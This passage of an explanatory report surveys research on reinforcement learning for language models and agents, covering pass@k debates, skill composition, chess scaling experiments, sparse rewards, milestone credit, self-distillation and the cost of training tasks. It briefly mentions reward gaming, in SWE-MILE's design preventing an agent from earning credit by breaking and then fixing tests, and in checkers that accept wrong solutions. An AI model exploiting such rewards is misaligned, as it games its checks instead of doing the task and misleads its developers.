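Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would change the result. ProRL, an Nvidia project, is the main attempt to find out. It starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and trains it for an unusually long time. A penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy, and ProRL periodically resets that copy so that learning can continue. ProRL argues that base models overtake RL-trained ones only in subjects where the base model is already well trained, and that RL can expand reasoning substantially elsewhere.

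Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested ProRL's two models with 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question. The later model and the original both solved 2,388 questions. The later model also solved 48 that the original never solved, but it failed on 175 that the original had solved at least once. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics, which partly supports the ProRL developers, but losses outnumbered gains there too.

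Those totals leave out the largest improvements. On a hard graph-coloring task, where connected points must get different colors, ProRL raised the success rate on a single attempt from 12% to 96%. With 2,048 attempts, both the base model and the ProRL model solved every question, so the task counts as one where RL added nothing. On a leg-counting task, the ProRL model scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the base model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30%, compared with 40% for the base model.

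### What pass@k leaves out

A language model gives every possible sequence of tokens a nonzero probability, so with unlimited attempts it would solve every problem, as would generating tokens at random. "Can't solve" in these studies therefore means "didn't solve in *k* attempts". Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that their base models succeed within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number.

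Repeated attempts are useful only to someone who can pick out the one that worked, such as a programmer with a complete test suite. An agent that works alone for eight hours, or that sends emails and edits a live database, usually gets one try. For such an agent, pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, is the more relevant measure, though it doesn't show whether a gain came from solving new problems or from solving old ones more reliably.

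The distinction between adding an ability and making existing successes more reliable also becomes less clear as tasks get longer. Suppose a task has ten steps, each as hard as one of those graph-coloring questions, with no chance to correct a mistake. The original model, at 12% per step, would finish with probability 0.12¹⁰, or about 6 in 10 billion. After RL, at 96% per step, it would finish 66% of the time. We could not detect the original model's ability to do the whole task in any practical number of attempts. By Yue and colleagues' test, RL would have added an ability, although it only made the model more reliable at steps it could already sometimes do.

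### Learning to combine skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that RL can also teach a model to combine skills in ways it couldn't before. In their test, a model predicts what happens to a string of letters. They found that RL can teach a model that already knows two functions, such as one that reverses a string and one that doubles each letter, to apply one to the output of the other.

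Artificial tasks like this let researchers control what the model has already seen. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* goes further and uses a model pretrained only on known rules for rewriting symbols. After RL, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved, even with far more attempts. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. RL-trained models coped with more numbers and with unfamiliar arrangements of the arithmetic, although some lopsided arrangements stayed hard.

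Combining skills also helps on ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) links two problems so that the answer to the first becomes an input to the second. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs reached 69% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40% after RL on single problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 58% to 78%.

Other experiments found no such effect. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with RL on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each skill but seldom solved problems that needed two skills at once. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chains of three to five problems. RL helped a lot if the earlier fine-tuning had included some two-problem chains, but otherwise it brought no improvement, even though the model had every separate skill.

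Differences in training probably explain most of this disagreement. *OMEGA* left combined problems out of the RL, so the model was never rewarded for combining skills. The models in *Select and Improve* did face combined problems, but without earlier examples they may have succeeded too rarely for RL to reinforce anything. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while transfer in the other direction is weaker. This favors training agents on whole multi-step tasks over training them on one tool at a time.

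### The same test on agents

An agent combines skills whenever one search depends on the result of another. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, it must first identify the director. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 search questions and then gave it 64 attempts at each of 100 new two-step questions. The trained model solved five questions that the original model had missed, but failed one that the original had solved. Its lead over the original also grew with more attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found.

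Zhai and colleagues present this as a real expansion of what the agent can do, but the evidence is thin. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen by chance about 22% of the time. A question that the original model solves on 2% of attempts has a 27% chance of going unsolved in all 64 attempts. With a single attempt, the trained agent did slightly worse than the original, at 33.5% against 36.3%, which is a poor result for an agent that works alone. Their own analysis suggests that RL shifted the model toward strategies it already had.

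After supervised fine-tuning on the same 200 questions, the model could no longer solve seven of the two-step questions and could solve only three new ones. The average number of different search sequences per question fell from 40 to 15. Wu and colleagues found the reverse in mathematics. Fine-tuning kept or widened the set of solvable problems on all six benchmarks, while RL narrowed it on four. Their training set was far larger, so the number and variety of demonstrations may matter more than the choice between fine-tuning and RL.

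Composer 2's best score out of several attempts rose during RL, which Cursor takes as a sign that RL was widening the range of tasks the model could solve. This is encouraging, but the model from before RL could still overtake the trained one if both were given more attempts.

### Chess from pretraining to RL

All these studies take the pretrained model as given. To learn how pretraining affects RL, researchers have to vary both, which is too expensive with large language models. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues varied both using chess, where data are plentiful, small models play reasonably well and a program can check every move.

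The study pretrained language models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the next move in human games from Lichess. It then fine-tuned the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move, and trained them with GRPO on chess puzzles. The reward was 1 if every move matched the known solution and 0 otherwise. The study covers 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. Its comparison of budgets uses models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters, each with 8 to 11 different amounts of pretraining.

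Pretraining loss predicted the result after RL very well. With 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL, the rank correlation between loss and pass@1 had a strength of 0.93, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched perfectly. With 10²⁰ FLOP it was 0.99, so more RL did not wash out the differences between base models. Models that had seen more pretraining tokens also improved faster during RL. Before a run starts to level off, Shen and colleagues describe its success rate as

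R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

Here *L* is the pretraining loss, *N* the number of parameters, *T* the number of pretraining tokens and *C* the RL compute. *C_ref* is a fixed reference amount of RL compute, 10²⁰ FLOP. The function *f* gives the success rate at *C_ref*, and *g* gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The gain depends mainly on *T* and less on *N*.

Two invented models illustrate the effect. The weaker one has f = 0.50 and g = 0.10, and the better-pretrained one has f = 0.65 and g = 0.13.

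| RL compute (FLOP) | Weaker base model | Better base model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 30% | 39% | 9 points |
| 10¹⁹ | 40% | 52% | 12 points |
| 10²⁰ | 50% | 65% | 15 points |

The better model starts ahead and gains more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The weaker model would need about 32 times as much RL compute to reach 65%, assuming its curve stayed straight that far. Shen and colleagues found that pretraining loss also predicted the ceiling for their 20-million-parameter models, whose curves did flatten.

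They repeated part of the experiment in mathematics, using 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. Again, checkpoints with lower loss did better after RL, and those trained on more tokens improved faster. This makes the pattern less likely to be peculiar to chess, but the actual numbers don't carry over. The chess models have a vocabulary of 81 tokens and need no knowledge of the world, and even the largest models in the study are tiny by current standards.

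### Buried moves and wrong ones

Shen and colleagues also used chess to see which moves RL made more likely. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the fine-tuned model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three. But it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already ranked first, while the correct move stayed outside the top three. Presumably, training that reinforces a habit on easier puzzles can also strengthen it on puzzles where it is a mistake.

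This evidence gives some support to both sides of the dispute. A move with a 1% probability would appear at least once in 256 samples about 92% of the time, so RL did not invent such moves. But if a solution needs three of them in a row, its probability is one in a million, and even thousands of attempts would probably miss it.

RL helped the models consider more alternatives at each turn and choose better among them, but it hardly made them look further ahead. They still struggled to find continuations longer than five moves.

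### Dividing compute between pretraining and RL

The chess experiments also show how to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. For the 20-million-parameter model, the share of compute that went to RL in the best runs rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. At small budgets, starting RL early didn't make up for a weak base model. Once the base model was good enough, RL improved it more than further pretraining did. The fitted formula gives similar shares for larger models, from about 20% at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million.

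These shares are for pass@1. On pass@16, RL barely improves the larger models and sometimes makes them slightly worse, and more pretraining is often the better use of compute. A developer who plans to sample many solutions and check them should therefore pretrain for longer than one who needs the first attempt to succeed.

At a 32% share, RL uses nearly half as much compute as everything else combined. Labs that use as much compute for RL as for pretraining already exceed that share, but the chess results can't show whether that is too much. Labs can also reuse one base model for several rounds of RL, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's base model, and the chess budgets don't account for the compute this saves.

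### Do better base models make better agents?

If the chess pattern holds for agents, a developer whose RL run has leveled off can make further gains by starting again from a better base model. Cursor tested part of this while preparing Composer 2. It gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model three different amounts of extra pretraining on code, then put each version through the same short fine-tuning and the same RL run. Versions with lower loss before RL earned higher reward after it. But the test covered only three versions of one model, and comparing them after a fixed number of updates doesn't show whether the better versions learned faster or only started with higher reward.

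Base models from different companies are harder to compare, because most can't operate as agents at all. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) ran six base models on SWE-bench Verified, and five solved no tasks. One of the five was the base model of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which solves 80.6% of the tasks after post-training. Base models often fail to write a tool call in the required format, so end-to-end pass@k is a poor measure of how well they understand code.

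Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by using successful rollouts from stronger agents. They reran the tests after code changes to find the first step at which the tests passed. They then gave each base model everything up to that step, let it continue 32 times, and checked whether any continuation fixed the problem. Across ten base models, the ranking on this evaluation nearly matched the ranking of the finished models on SWE-bench Verified, with a correlation of 0.95. The correlation for HumanEval, which tests models on writing short standalone functions, was −0.39.

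This suggests that much of an agent's eventual skill is already present in some form before post-training. But companies with better pretraining probably have better post-training too, which would produce the same match. To address this, Yu and colleagues gave three of the base models identical supervised fine-tuning, and the order stayed the same, at 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2%. Cursor's small experiment is still the more direct test of RL, because Yu and colleagues didn't use RL in theirs.

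Among the largest models, the best evidence that better base models raise the returns to RL is Fable 5.2's lead over Opus 5.5 on the Remote Labor Index. Fable 5.2's larger base model may explain much of that lead. If better base models do raise the returns to RL, OpenAI and Anthropic should gain more from their next RL runs than from further training on their old base models, because their pretraining loss fell rapidly during 2026.

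Developers of smaller models can more cheaply start by training them on a stronger model's successes. *CodeScout* (2026) fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 4,000 successful code searches by a 14-billion-parameter agent. RL then raised the smaller model's reward steeply for about 20 updates, after which the reward leveled off.

In *CoScale-RL*, Chen, Gao and Wu (2026) explain why such help matters. If a model solves a problem 0.1% of the time, RL may need 10,000 or more rollouts on that problem for a stable update, since even 10,000 would contain only about ten successes. They fine-tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter model on several solutions to each problem, some from a much larger model, before applying RL. The combination raised its accuracy on new problems of the same kind from 2.6% to 14.2%, while RL alone raised it to 3.5%. The developer of the world's strongest model has no stronger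 model to learn from, so it has to get the first successes from better pretraining or human experts, or run an enormous number of rollouts.

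## How much can a model learn from one pass-or-fail result on a long task?

A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt took. If the agent almost never completes the task, the result carries far less than a bit, and the model learns nothing from most groups of rollouts. Reinforcement learning (RL) on long tasks therefore takes a lot of compute, but agents can learn more from it than you would expect from counting bits. A bit about success can be more useful than a bit about text, and developers have found ways to learn more from each rollout. Most of these methods require extra knowledge about the task, such as which tests failed or what a half-finished solution should look like.

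### Bits per token

The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit of information when both answers are equally likely. Ord uses bits to compare pretraining with RL in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). In pretraining, the model is trained to predict every token in the text. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, or about 11 once the model knows how common each token is. Late in pretraining, when the model can guess much of the text from context, each token still supplies about 3 bits.

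In RL on task success, the checker reports once per rollout. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, the result carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. At a 50% success rate, this comes to exactly 1 bit. At 1%, the two terms are 0.066 and 0.014, so the result carries about 0.08 bits. A success would be very informative, but 99 times out of 100 the checker reports the failure that everyone expected. The formula is symmetric, so an agent that already succeeds 99% of the time also gets only 0.08 bits per rollout. As Ord points out, this is awkward for developers who want to make agents reliable enough for practical use.

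Ord then divides the information from one result by the number of tokens in the rollout. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 12,000 tokens or more for a competition mathematics problem, so it received less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For agents, he starts from METR's tests of o3, which allowed about 16 million tokens of input and output per task. He guesses that o3 wrote about a million tokens on tasks where it succeeded half the time, which would mean less than one bit per million tokens. Pretraining provides 3 bits per token, about three million times as much.

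Ord infers that this shortage of information will limit the breadth of the abilities RL can produce more than their depth. He suggests that RL can make an agent extremely good at the tasks it trains on, but will produce fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with each larger pretraining run.

### A task of 500 steps

If each step of a task has an independent 99% chance of success and a single mistake ruins the attempt, the chance of finishing *n* steps is 0.99ⁿ.

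| Steps | Success rate | Bits per rollout | Groups of eight with no success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.95 | 2.6% |
| 200 | 13% | 0.57 | 32% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.06 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.0007 | 99.97% |

When a task takes 500 steps, about 95% of groups of attempts contain no success, so the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. One success takes 152 attempts on average, or about 76,000 steps. A 500-step rollout yields roughly 80 times less information per step than a 100-step one, partly because it is five times as long.

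Real agents don't follow this formula exactly, because they can notice a mistake and fix it, which makes long tasks easier than the table suggests. They can also misread the task at the start and waste every later step. Still, low success rates on long tasks are common. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, put the success rate of open models on such tasks at roughly one in ten or lower before training. At a 5% success rate, 66% of groups of eight attempts contain no success.

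Training on shorter tasks can turn a long task that was nearly useless for training into a reasonable one, even if the agent has never practiced it. By the same arithmetic, if the shorter tasks halve the error rate, so that each step succeeds 99.5% of the time, the success rate on the 500-step task rises from 0.7% to 8%. The share of groups with at least one success rises from 5% to 49%.

### Which steps deserve the credit?

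Even when a group contains a success, credit assignment remains a problem. In the 500-step example, the average attempt has five bad steps and 495 good ones. When such an attempt fails, GRPO makes all 500 steps less probable by the same amount, and it takes many rollouts for the difference between good and bad steps to stand out from the noise.

In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI measured how this noise grows with length. They used simulated control tasks with small neural networks, which needed little enough computation that the researchers could estimate the ideal update from about two million attempts. When they lengthened the attempts from 5 actions to 200, a fortyfold increase, the ratio of noise to signal in GRPO's updates rose about 41-fold in a pendulum task and 28-fold in a running-robot task.

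If noise grows in proportion to a task's length, a developer needs proportionally more rollouts for an equally reliable update. Each rollout is also longer, so the compute needed for the update grows roughly with the square of the task's length. According to *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026), a method that uses only final results may, in the worst case, need a number of checks that grows exponentially with the length of the output. Checking the work after every token removes that exponential growth. Worst cases are a poor guide to typical training, but they explain why so much research tries to grade the intermediate steps of a rollout.

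### Hours per rollout

Long rollouts can also take hours to run. *QWENGYRE* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Alibaba built to train agents that write whole software repositories from a description. With a 122-billion-parameter model, the average rollout took 1.93 hours. Alibaba ran 16 rollouts per task, and because the update compares all 16, none could be used until the slowest finished, which took 2.96 hours on average.

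Alibaba's largest model, Qwen 3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters, was slower still. On 61% of the tasks, the slowest rollout lasted at least four hours. The training system reassigns chips to weight updates as rollouts finish, and it completed 48 updates in 75 hours. With a fixed division of the same chips, the updates would have taken 135 hours. Better scheduling reduces the waiting but can't shorten individual rollouts, so a developer may wait days to find out whether a new training recipe works on such tasks.

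The training did work, however. The model's score on NL2RepoBench, a test of building repositories, rose from 52.5% to 58.5%. Each update used 512 rollouts, so the whole run used 24,576. If every rollout had received only a pass or a fail, the results would have contained at most 24,576 bits, or about 3 kilobytes. (Alibaba gave credit for partial progress, including work that an agent had finished before it ran out of time, so the true figure was probably higher.)

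### What a bit is worth

Ord acknowledges that the value of information depends on what it is about. Whether an attempt succeeded always matters for the task, but the exact wording of a hasty internet comment is hardly useful for anything. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) divides the information in a dataset into structure that a model with limited computing power can learn and randomness that it can't. In its measurements of web text, chess games and images, structure made up only a tiny fraction of the total in each. Most of the 3 bits per token that pretraining supplies may therefore be of little use.

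Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how few adjustable numbers RL needs to improve a model. They froze a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and let training adjust 13 numbers (26 bytes) that controlled fixed patterns of change across the network. RL on grade-school mathematics problems raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning with the same 13 numbers reached 83%. With 120 numbers, RL reached 95% and fine-tuning 84%.

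Their explanation is that a reward separates signal from noise. Over many rollouts, whatever helps the model succeed correlates with reward, and everything else averages out. A written demonstration doesn't mark which parts matter, so the model has to imitate the author's phrasing along with the method. RL needs fewer bits because more of them are about the task.

The result doesn't hold equally for every model. On a set of six mathematics benchmarks, training 196 numbers gave the same Qwen model 87% of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion weights. A Qwen model specialized in mathematics got only 29% of its possible improvement that way. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining. A few bytes may be enough to bring out a skill the model mostly has, but an agent would need far more to learn an unfamiliar programming language.

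Ord's calculation is thus a better guide to how much new knowledge RL can add than to how much it can improve an agent's performance, which is compatible with his guess about depth and breadth. The calculation doesn't support a tight limit on how well agents can perform long tasks, and their time horizons have kept growing rapidly since his essay, though not through RL alone.

### Tasks near a 50% success rate

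The simplest remedy is to avoid tasks that are too hard or too easy. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) gives the chance that a group of *G* rollouts all end the same way as pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, where *p* is the success rate. For groups of eight at a 50% success rate, that is 0.8%, so almost every group contributes to training. Updates are also larger when the success rate is near 50%. *Actor-Curator* (2026) gives the average size of the advantage as 2√(p(1 − p)), which is 1 at a 50% success rate and 0.2 at 1%.

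A developer must first measure the success rate by running rollouts, or train a model to predict it. A predictor that can't distinguish a task the agent always solves from one it never solves will assign 50% to both, even though neither is useful for training. The developer also needs a steady supply of new tasks as the agent improves.

Even with perfectly chosen tasks, a rollout provides at most one bit of information. In the worked example, an agent whose steps are 99% reliable has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9% reliability, it has the same chance on a 693-step task. The best training task is always about as long as the agent's time horizon, so an agent with a tenfold longer horizon needs ten times as many steps to get the same bit.

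Hints can make a task that is too hard useful for training. *AutoScaffold* (2026) shows mathematically that hints help most when they give the model its first successes on tasks it always failed. If a hint is too strong, nearly every attempt succeeds and the learning signal disappears again. In *Environments as Scaffold*, Yuan, Jin and Cao (2026) had the environment suggest actions early in training and later give more detailed descriptions of what had happened. When tested without this help, the agents scored 2.8 points higher on average than agents trained the ordinary way, across two small Qwen models and three RL algorithms.

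The hints had a side effect. Some test requests lacked information the agent needed, and the right response was to ask for it. On these, one model scored 34% after training with hints and 41% after training without them. Yuan, Jin and Cao suspect that the agents had learned to follow cues too readily.

### Branching from saved states

An agent that fails at step 400 may have done the first 399 steps correctly, and starting over discards that work. *SPROUT* saves a copy of the disk and the matching context after every turn, so that a new attempt can start from any point in an old one.

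During training, the agent first makes two full attempts at a task. The same model then chooses a point in each attempt where three new attempts branch off, for a total of eight. If both of the first attempts failed, the model also sees the checker's diagnostics, such as which tests failed, and writes the first move of each branch. Each branch then continues without help. Training leaves the diagnostics out of the model's input, so the model has to learn to make the better move without them.

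The experiment trained Qwen3.8-27B on real software tasks and tested it on three benchmarks. (The DeepSWE benchmark merely shares its name with Together AI's agent.)

| Benchmark | Before RL | Standard GRPO | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | 62.7% | 74.5% | 84.3% |
| DeepSWE | 37.2% | 33.6% | 40.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 49.4% | 39.3% | 64.0% |

SPROUT beat standard GRPO by 13.9 points on average, and each update took 2.28 hours instead of 3.77. But standard GRPO left the model worse than it was before RL on two of the three benchmarks, so the 13.9-point margin exaggerates what branching would add to a training run that went well. Compared with the model before RL, SPROUT gained 13.2 points on average, but only 3.5 on DeepSWE.

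Most of the benefit also seems to come from the diagnostics and the opening moves, rather than from returning to a saved state alone. In a separate test without training, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 42.5% of the DeepSWE tasks with one attempt each and 85.8% with SPROUT's full method. It solved 49.6% when it returned to a saved state but got no opening move, and 53.1% when the model choosing the branches was told only that the attempt had failed.

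Adding more simultaneous branches soon helps very little. Going from 4 to 32 raised the share of solved tasks only from 75.2% to 77.9%. Running eight branches one after another, each informed by the previous failure, solved 91.2% with far fewer tokens, but each branch has to wait for the one before it to finish.

The method depends on an environment that the developer can save and restore exactly. *SPROUT* forbids background processes so that everything worth saving is on the disk. An agent that has emailed a customer or placed an order on a live website can't go back to the step before.

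### Credit for milestones

Another approach is to reward progress during the task, as Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did in *SWE-MILE* for agents that repair software. Their method tracks how many of the relevant files the agent has read and how many of the previously failing tests now pass. Each step earns credit for the change it makes to these measures, and loses credit if it breaks something that worked.

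Suppose a bug involves two files and four failing tests, and 100 other tests already pass. With the paper's weights, a step that opens one of the two files earns 0.05 × 1/2 = 0.025. A step that fixes one of the four tests earns 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.05. A step that breaks one of the 100 passing tests loses 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.5 × 1/100) = 0.021. If the agent repairs the damage, it only gets back what it lost, so it can't gain credit by breaking tests and fixing them. Earlier steps also get a small share of the credit for later ones, because a good edit often depends on an earlier search. The method adds all of this to the ordinary advantage for passing or failing, which ranges from −1 to 1.

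The method checks which tests pass after each of the agent's edits by repeating the edits in a second copy of the environment and running the tests there while the agent keeps working. This added only about two seconds to a rollout.

On SWE-bench Verified, the model solved 53.6% of the tasks before training, 58.2% after GRPO and 63.8% after SWE-MILE. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set, the figures were 30.8%, 33.9% and 39.3%. The agent also took fewer turns on SWE-bench Verified, averaging 82 after SWE-MILE compared with 114 after GRPO. Removing the milestone credit but keeping the other changes lowered the SWE-bench Verified score from 63.8% to 59.4%, so the milestones account for most of the improvement over GRPO.

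The method needs a good set of tests and a list of relevant files. The list can come from the official fix, but then an agent that finds a different valid solution may get less credit for reading the files it needed. When Cui and colleagues raised the reward weights past a certain point, performance fell, especially when they raised the weight on passing tests. They suggest that strong rewards for progress discourage the agent from exploring.

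### Tasks with a hidden answer key

Many long tasks have no tests for the intermediate stages, so Hu and colleagues at Adobe built tasks that do. One of them asks the agent to assemble a clean sales database from six months of messy retail records. A program first generates the correct data, which the agent never sees. It then corrupts the data in known ways, for example by duplicating some records and deleting others. Because the program knows what the data should look like after each stage of the repair, it can score the agent's progress Φ from 0 to 1 at any moment. The reward for a whole rollout is

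R = (1 if the task passes, otherwise 0) + 0.25 × Φ

A failed attempt that got 80% of the way earns a reward of 0.2, and one that got 20% of the way earns 0.05. The model can therefore still learn something from a group in which every attempt fails. A passing attempt earns 1.25, so an agent can never do better by settling for partial progress.

RL on these tasks with only a pass-or-fail reward did not improve a 9-billion-parameter model, whose average score on a set of long computing and mathematics tasks from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam stayed at 0.25. With the progress reward, the score rose to 0.29, and each update took 9.0 GPU-hours instead of 16.7. Partial credit clearly improved, but the share of attempts that solved a task completely rose only from 6% to 7%.

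Larger models gained more. On 18 difficult tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a 27-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 4% to 10%, and a 320-billion-parameter model's rose from 29% to 37%. The share of tasks that the larger model solved at least once in five attempts stayed at 56%. So progress rewards mostly made the larger model more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes solve, as RL often does without such rewards.

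These rewards require a program that can check whether each stage of the task was done correctly. Such a program can be written for repairing a database, but it is much harder to write for designing a product or investigating an open scientific question, where nobody knows in advance what the correct intermediate results are.

### When a critic pays for itself

PPO's critic can estimate progress without an answer key by predicting the chance of success from the attempt so far. If the prediction rises from 30% to 60% after a step, the step probably helped, and PPO gives it credit. The critic learns from the same pass-or-fail results, but it combines results from many past rollouts that reached similar situations.

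Wei and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. In the test closest to real agent work, a 4-billion-parameter model learned to complete tasks in a terminal, with up to 64 turns per attempt. PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 or 512 rollouts, but the two methods were within 0.6 points of each other with batches of 2,048.

The critic saved a lot of compute when batches were small. PPO, which trains a critic, matched GRPO's score with batches of 128 instead of 512, and used 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At the largest batch size, GRPO got the same score as PPO with 18% to 29% less compute because it had no critic to train. A critic helps mainly by reducing noise. Larger batches also reduce noise, but they don't remove the errors that an imperfect critic introduces.

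A critic helps more on longer tasks. When attempts at the pendulum task lasted 5 actions, GRPO needed a batch size of 4 to overtake the version of PPO that relied most on its critic. It needed 256 at 25 actions and 65,536 at 200 actions. On the running robot task with 200 actions, versions of PPO that relied less on the critic were still ahead of GRPO at the largest batch size. This would help explain why GLM-5.2's developers returned to PPO for long rollouts. The evidence from language models is weaker because Wei and colleagues trained each terminal agent only once. Their critic also had access to the grading tests and the desired final state, which an ordinary critic would not have.

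### Learning from hindsight

On-policy self-distillation tries to turn one result into a target for every token, as in pretraining. After the model attempts a task, a second copy of the same model acts as the teacher, so no stronger model is needed. The copy processes the attempt along with extra information, such as a correct solution or the error messages. At each token, it computes probabilities using that information, and training moves the original model's probabilities toward them.

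*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced a version of self-distillation called SDPO and argued that it removes the limit that pass-or-fail rewards place on the information a model gets. The paper reported that SDPO learned faster than GRPO and scored higher, including on programming problems. But Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, noticed that SDPO was trained and evaluated on the same programming problems, with some of the test cases held back from training.

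They repeated the experiment with separate problems for training and evaluation. On the new problems, GRPO raised three models' scores by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6 points, while SDPO lowered them by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points. On the training problems, SDPO learned faster at first, but GRPO overtook it after about 160 updates on two of the three models.

The results were similar on science questions. Training one model on chemistry with SDPO raised its chemistry score from 41% to 78%, compared with 69% for GRPO. But SDPO also lowered the model's average score in the other subjects by 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it by 1.6.

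One likely cause is that the copy with the answer doesn't need to stop and reconsider. Imitating it trains the model to skip that step, even though the model needs it when it doesn't have the answer. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that suppressing a model's expressions of uncertainty can make its reasoning substantially worse, even when it trains on correct solutions.

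Self-distillation may work better when used only to get training started. *I-SDPO* (2026) uses it only while every rollout in a group fails, then switches to ordinary rewards once successes appear. On a set of science questions, this method scored 70.3%, compared with 65.7% for SDPO throughout and 56.7% for GRPO. The test used one 8-billion-parameter model and one benchmark.

For agents, *ECOS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses results from the environment to decide how far to trust the copy's advice. The method compares commands the agent tried in similar situations and gives more weight to advice that favors the ones that worked better. On unfamiliar household tasks in a text-based simulator, its 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter agents beat GRPO by 11.0 and 7.6 points. The comparison needs situations that recur, as they often do in a simulated kitchen. Cui and colleagues point out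 that in software engineering, two attempts seldom pass through the same state.

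## Are there enough training tasks, and can their grading be trusted?

Developers can now generate coding and office-software tasks by the tens of thousands, so the number of tasks isn't the main limit on reinforcement learning (RL), but good tasks are harder to get. A task is useful only if the agent sometimes succeeds at it, the environment can be rerun from the same state, and the checker accepts all correct solutions and nothing else. Much valuable work outside software can't be rerun from the same state. In one large collection of generated tasks, about three quarters either were never solved by the agent or had a checker that rejected correct solutions or accepted wrong ones.

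### What a task costs, and who builds it

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment companies and AI labs for an Epoch AI newsletter. Several wanted tasks that the model already passes at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested discarding a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%. Developers therefore measure difficulty before training. For the models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia had stronger models solve a set of financial research questions, then assigned each question to fine-tuning or RL based on how hard it proved.

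Most interviewees said a task costs $200 to $2,000, though rare software tasks reach $20,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, according to SemiAnalysis, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. One copy can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often supports only one. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five.

These prices look lower next to the cost of training. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assume 64 attempts at a task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and a price of $15 per million tokens. One use of the task costs 64 × 0.5 × $15 = $480, and five uses over several training runs cost $2,400. They argue that a lab spending that much on compute shouldn't economize on the task, and they expected task prices of a few thousand dollars by August 2026. Their company, Mechanize,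 sells such tasks. Also, $15 was the retail price of Grok 4's output, not xAI's cost of producing it, but the argument holds even if the compute costs a third as much.

The sums are large but affordable. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each, and using them as Erdil and colleagues assume would cost another $1.2 billion in compute.

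By January 2026, more than 35 startups were selling environments. Older data companies such as Surge and Mercor also sell them, and the labs have their own teams. A Scale AI executive told Kantrowitz (*Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, 2026) that more than half of the company's training work involved RL by February, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Barber and Denain's interviewees considered quality control the main bottleneck. Experts are fairly easy to find, but someone has to make sure they do the work themselves instead of handing it to a chatbot.

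### How many tasks do models train on?

Developers count environments differently. Nvidia counts a whole kind of work, such as mathematics or safety, as one environment, while Microsoft AI counts each restored code repository as one.

| Model | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24,667 coding, 50,275 search and 5,908 code-notebook tasks, plus 4,417 general tasks in 1,827 generated environments |
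| GLM-5 | over 10,000 software environments in nine programming languages |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 21 environments, each covering a kind of work |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 265,617 coding environments that passed automatic checks |

The first three rows come from *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), *GLM-5* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026).

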